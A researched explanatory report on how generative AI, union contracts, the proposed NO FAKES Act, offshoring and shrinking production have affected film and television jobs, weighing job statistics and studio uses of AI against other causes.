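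The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone, not just performers, a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

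There appear to be no reports of a full Senate vote on the bill by early December. Senators introduced earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, but those did not pass. If Congress doesn't pass this one before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The act would help an actor whose face appears in a stranger's fake advertisement, which no union contract can prevent. It would do less for an actor pressured to sign away rights to get a job, because a license makes the copy lawful. It wouldn't stop a company from using a Synthetic, which copies no identifiable person.

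### Will strict rules push AI work elsewhere?

One objection to the AI rules is that they may send work to companies that don't have to follow them. A studio that wants a synthetic character must notify the union, bargain and risk arbitration, while an independent AI company can make one without any of these steps. If the independent company's films are much cheaper, the rules could eliminate union members' jobs instead of protecting them.

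The usual argument for why studios will accept the rules is that they need union talent. SAG-AFTRA members aren't supposed to work for companies without a union contract, and the WGA has a similar rule for writers. A company that wants a well-known actor in even one role will therefore usually have to sign SAG-AFTRA's contract and follow its AI rules for the whole cast.

This reply is convincing for most big films and television series. Companies already had good reasons to avoid union contracts, such as minimum pay, residuals and benefit contributions, but the major studios kept signing them. The AI rules probably add little to those costs on a film that mostly uses human actors.

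This argument is less convincing for work that needs no famous people. A maker of vertical dramas or cheap online videos may not want any union members, and a company that generates its whole cast has no actors whom the union could keep from working for it. These are also the productions where AI could save the largest share of the budget. Stricter rules for the major studios wouldn't protect actors in these productions.

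The *Fortnite* case offers some support for both sides. SAG-AFTRA could challenge the AI Vader only because Epic's subsidiary had a union contract. But less than a year later, Epic gave outside creators, many of whom have probably never signed a union contract, tools to make talking AI characters. Epic had its own reasons to offer the feature, so this doesn't show that the union's rules caused the change.

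Weaker rules would not solve the problem either. If the unions let studios use Synthetics freely to keep the work under contract, the studios would have little reason to hire actors for those roles. Union members would gain only if the studios paid for the Synthetics or hired people to work on them. To protect jobs outside the major studios, the unions would do better to organize more companies or seek laws that apply to everyone.

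## What is known about AI's effect on film and television jobs?

American film and video production lost about a third of its jobs between late 2022 and early 2026, but nobody has measured how many of them AI eliminated. Fewer series, the 2023 strikes and filming abroad explain much of the decline. Studios have started using AI for effects, animation and dubbing. The three 2026 contracts do little for most people who do that work.

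### The official count

The most detailed monthly figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). Companies that make films, programs and videos employed 289,100 people in October 2022, the highest number of the past decade, and 185,200 in February 2026. The size of the decline depends a good deal on the starting month:

| Starting point | Jobs at that time | Change by February 2026 |
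|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 234,000 | -21% |
| October 2022, the peak | 289,100 | -36% |
| April 2023, just before the writers' strike | 251,800 | -26% |
| December 2023, the first full month after both strikes | 227,800 | -19% |

More than a third of the job loss since the peak came before May 2023. ChatGPT had been out for only five months by then, so AI can hardly have caused much of that early part. The February 2026 figure is preliminary, and January's count was 15,000 higher.

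More recent figures cover a wider group that includes movie theaters and music recording. This group had 426,900 jobs in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2026). By October 2026 it had 328,400, or 23% fewer, according to the bureau's *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. The October job count was slightly higher than August's.

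The unemployment rate for the same group jumped from 10.7% in September to 19.3% in October, even though the number of jobs rose. The rate comes from a separate household survey that probably reaches few film workers, so the jump may be mostly due to chance.

These figures can't show AI's effect on jobs, because the bureau counts jobs without recording why employers cut them. In its short explanation of the decline, the bureau mentions the pandemic and the strikes but not AI. The figures also provide little information about union members, who held only 11% of the jobs in the wider group in 2025. The bureau counted 19,410 actors and 39,270 producers and directors in the group that year.

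Automation should let companies produce more with less labor, but productivity figures don't separate its effect from those of other changes. Output per hour in the wider group rose 21% in 2023 and 6.7% in 2024. The 2023 jump came during the strikes, when companies could keep selling finished films and programs while many of their workers were idle. Some of the 2024 increase could be due to AI, but it could also reflect other changes, such as a shift toward productions that need smaller crews.

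### Union members at work

Of the three unions, the WGA has published the most detailed figures. It counted 3,138 television writing jobs in the 2022-23 season and 1,819 in 2023-24, which the strike shortened. The number of series fell from 362 to 228.

The number of writing jobs per series is a rough measure of whether studios were replacing writers on the series they still made. It fell from about 8.7 in the first season to 8.0 in the second, but it had been even lower in 2019-20, at 7.9, well before ChatGPT. If the ratio had stayed the same between the two seasons, the drop in the number of series alone would have eliminated about 1,160 of the 1,319 lost jobs, or 88%. Smaller writing staffs account for the rest.

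Writing jobs at the three lowest levels fell 46%, compared with 40% at the highest levels. AI might hurt beginners first, since studios could use it for the simpler tasks they give junior writers, but the lowest levels' share of all writing jobs fell only from 26% to 25%, which is too small a change to show that AI was replacing beginners. These figures are also from 2023-24, when AI was much worse at writing than it is now.

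The decline in film writing jobs is harder to explain. The number of films made under the guild's contract hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, yet the number of WGA West screenwriters working in the first nine months of the year fell 15%. Their total earnings fell only 6%, so those who still had work earned more on average. Studios may have ordered fewer scripts for films they might never make, or hired fewer writers per script. AI could have contributed to either, but so could the strike and tighter budgets. The guild blamed the contraction of the industry and did not list AI among the causes in television.

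Longer-run figures also show the slump, but not its cause. In 2023, 5,501 writers worked, 19.5% fewer than the year before, and their total earnings fell about 32% to $1.29 billion, according to TheWrap (2024). In 2025, 27% fewer WGA West members reported any earnings than at the peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, a short summary of a Deadline article.

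Writers with little work may also lose their health coverage. According to the WGA, writers will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify from July 2027. That is about 15% more than the minimum when the guild made its deal.

SAG-AFTRA and the DGA don't seem to have published comparable recent counts of members at work. Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, spoke to members in October 2026 about how hard it had become to pay dues and qualify for health insurance. Fuster (2026), in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, attributes the difficulty to declining job opportunities and reports that it affects thousands of members. Before the directors' talks, their negotiators Avnet and Gaviola (2026), in *A 2026 Negotiations Update*, listed declining production, AI, studio consolidation and rising health costs as problems, without ranking them.

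### Fewer series, and more filming abroad

The number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025, according to a study by Los Angeles County and the research firm CVL Economics, cited in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). The guild says the number fell because investors wanted streaming services to become profitable sooner, while cable television was losing subscribers and programs.

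Los Angeles also lost work to other places. Production of films for theaters fell 52% there between 2019 and 2025, and the county attributes more than three-quarters of that decline to lost market share. AI is a poor explanation for lost market share, because a studio can use the same software in London as in Los Angeles. All other causes, including AI, would then account for less than 13 of the 52 percentage points.

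Los Angeles had 21.3% fewer film and television jobs in 2025 than in 2019, and national production jobs fell by about the same percentage. Much of the lost work therefore probably left the country instead of moving to other states.

Hollywood's unions commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to study the shift of production out of the United States. The study covers the major American studios' productions from 1999 to 2024, including films that cost at least $5 million and television episodes that cost at least $1 million. *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) reports that the share of film spending that went to movies shot at least partly in the United States fell from 74% to 42%.

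The share of the studios' cast and crew who worked on such productions fell similarly, from 72% to 43% in film and from 86% to 58% in television, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). The share of films fell much less, from 66% to 54%, which suggests that the largest productions were especially likely to leave.

The unions want a federal tax incentive for filming in the United States, so they had a reason to publicize these results. Still, the results fit the county's figures, and the study may understate the shift because it counts movies shot only partly in the United States as American. The study measures where studios film, not which tools they use, so it provides no evidence about AI.

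A count of filming days has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show why days were lost. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Los Angeles had 36,792 shoot days in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025. The count would fall by the same amount whether a studio generated a street scene with AI or filmed it in Canada.

Mergers will make the next few years' figures even harder to interpret. According to Hall, another report found that Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery put about 2,495 jobs at potential risk in Greater Los Angeles and about 6,000 worldwide. Many are corporate and technology jobs, which the writers', actors' and directors' contracts don't cover.

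### The argument that AI is already to blame

In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economist Joseph Politano (2026) makes a reasonable case that AI matters more than these explanations suggest. He points out that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs, including publishing, broadcasting and graphic design, while in-person entertainment is still growing. AI can produce text, images and sound but can't perform on a stage, so one would expect this pattern if it were replacing workers.

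But the internet could produce the same pattern. People who watch amateur videos on their phones spend less time on professional television, but they can still go to concerts. Politano acknowledges that publishing jobs had already been disappearing for decades, and that the effects of offshoring and Hollywood mergers are hard to separate from those of AI.

He also overstates how unusual the slump is. He writes that film employment in the summer of 2026 was lower than at any time since the 2008 recession, which is true only if one excludes the pandemic. In May 2020, production companies and movie theaters together employed about 160,000 people, about half as many as in early 2026.

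He argues that the evidence is so poor because media companies have reasons to hide their use of AI. Audiences may object, and AI material can weaken a copyright. The lack of evidence that AI has eliminated many jobs is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't.

### What studios have done with AI

The best-known example is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series on Netflix. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that the production had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects tools, and that the sequence would otherwise have been too expensive for the series.

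This use of AI may not have eliminated any effects artists' jobs. If the series couldn't have paid for a conventional sequence, the scene would have been made without a collapsing building. Effects artists could lose work when a studio uses the same method for shots it would have paid them to make. At ten times the speed, the studio would need to order ten times as many shots to provide the same hours of work.

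The second season of Amazon's biblical drama *House of David*, released in 2025, had more than 350 shots made with AI, according to Wired. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) quotes an article in The Verge that names Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Lionsgate among the studios that have started using AI. Amazon also uses AI for dubbing that matches an actor's lips to the new language, which affects the actors, translators and sound engineers who make ordinary dubbed versions.

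Some of the largest claimed savings are in animation. People Matters, a human resources publication, reports that AI is replacing work such as storyboarding, post-production clean-up and rigging (building the digital skeleton that lets an animator move a character). Some creators told another publication that they had cut the cost of animation projects by up to 90%. Animation budgets go largely to labor, so a saving that large would normally mean much less paid work per project. But 90% is the best case, and creators who use AI have an interest in making it look good.

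The same article reports that Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound recording jobs in the year to May 2026. The job figures come from the state's employment department and don't separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons, such as a series moving to Canada, so they don't show whether AI caused the decline.

### Checking a forecast from 2024

The most widely quoted forecast comes from *Future Unscripted*, published in January 2024 by CVL Economics, the firm that later worked on the Los Angeles County study. The firm surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023 for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups. Three-quarters said AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or combine jobs. The firm estimated that by 2026 AI would eliminate, replace or combine about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the total.

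Production companies lost 42,600 jobs between December 2023 and February 2026, a 19% drop in the federal count. Percentages are easier to compare than job numbers here, because CVL's total includes many jobs that the federal count of production companies leaves out. The 19% drop is close to the 21% in CVL's forecast, but it includes losses from all causes. If AI alone had eliminated 21% of jobs, the drop in series and the move of production abroad would explain none of the loss, and there is much better evidence for both of those causes than for AI.

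The 21.4% figure was probably too high as a forecast of jobs lost to AI, but it is harder to judge as a forecast of jobs that AI would change. A studio might combine the jobs of two sound editors and lay off one, or give both of them different tasks, and no official statistic records the difference. The forecast also runs to the end of 2026, so it still had some time left.

The survey may be more useful as a guide to which jobs employers wanted to automate. About a third of respondents expected AI to displace 3D modelers, sound editors and re-recording mixers, who combine a film's dialogue, music and effects. About a quarter expected it to displace sound designers, graphic designers and compositors, who combine separate images into one shot. The respondents may have known little about the tools in 2023, but documented uses of AI in effects and animation broadly match their opinions.

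### Where the losses fall and what the contracts cover

The most exposed jobs are mostly ones that the WGA, SAG-AFTRA and DGA contracts don't cover:

| Work | Evidence of AI's effect | Main protection in the three contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | Several documented uses, but no count of jobs lost | None |
| Storyboarding and animation | Claimed savings of up to 90% | None |
| Sound editing | A forecast from executives | None |
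| Background acting | No count of jobs lost | Replicas don't count toward the required number of human extras |
| Dubbing | Amazon's AI lip-sync dubbing | The original actor must consent, for productions that start filming in July 2027 or later |
| Entry-level television writing | A drop from 26% to 25% of writing jobs | Full pay for scripts based on AI drafts, and two writers during production on some series |

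The three agreements are likely to do little for effects, animation and sound workers, whose work studios have automated first. Each union bargains for the people it represents, so these workers have to rely on the crew and animation contracts, if they have a union contract at all. AI may have affected writers' and actors' jobs less partly because the 2023 rules made it less attractive to use.

The dubbing clause protects the original performer but not the dubbing actor who loses work. If an American actress consents to a Korean version in her own voice, she gets some control over it and perhaps a fee. The actress in Seoul who would have dubbed the role gets no fee and has no say under the American contract.

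### Which clauses could change hiring

The clauses most likely to preserve jobs require a company to employ a minimum number of people. The writers' rule on staffing during production does this, although its 2027 extension covers only series on which the writers' work overlaps with filming by up to three weeks. The actors' rule on background performers also sets a minimum for crowds, but does not cover jobs above that number. The directors' rule that people must perform members' duties sets no minimum.

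Even these clauses work only if a studio makes something. When a series disappears, so do about eight writing jobs, and a rule that requires two writers during production can't restore them. Astin told SAG-AFTRA's members that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch."

Rules on pay, such as the full price for a script based on an AI draft and the minimum fee for an actor's own replica, can also affect hiring by reducing what studios save by using AI. They have less effect when the savings come mainly from sets, travel and crew.

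The AMPTP said the directors' contract had "strong job protections," according to TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (2026). But the contract's limits on who may direct episodes mostly affect who gets an existing job, and its training in AI skills doesn't require studios to hire anyone.

A consent rule lets a performer refuse or ask for money, but if she agrees, other people may lose work. Suppose an actress lets a producer use her replica for scenes that would have taken four days to film. The producer may owe her four days' pay, but doesn't need the makeup artist, the camera crew or the driver for those days, and they had no part in her decision. Similarly, when a background actor agrees to let a studio reuse her replica in another film, the studio pays her for a day instead of hiring someone else.

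Notice requirements do even less to preserve jobs directly, because a studio can meet all of them and still employ fewer people. For example, the clause requiring a studio to tell the WGA about a training license doesn't stop it from using the resulting model for drafts, and a studio that has disclosed its AI plans to a director can still hire fewer effects artists.
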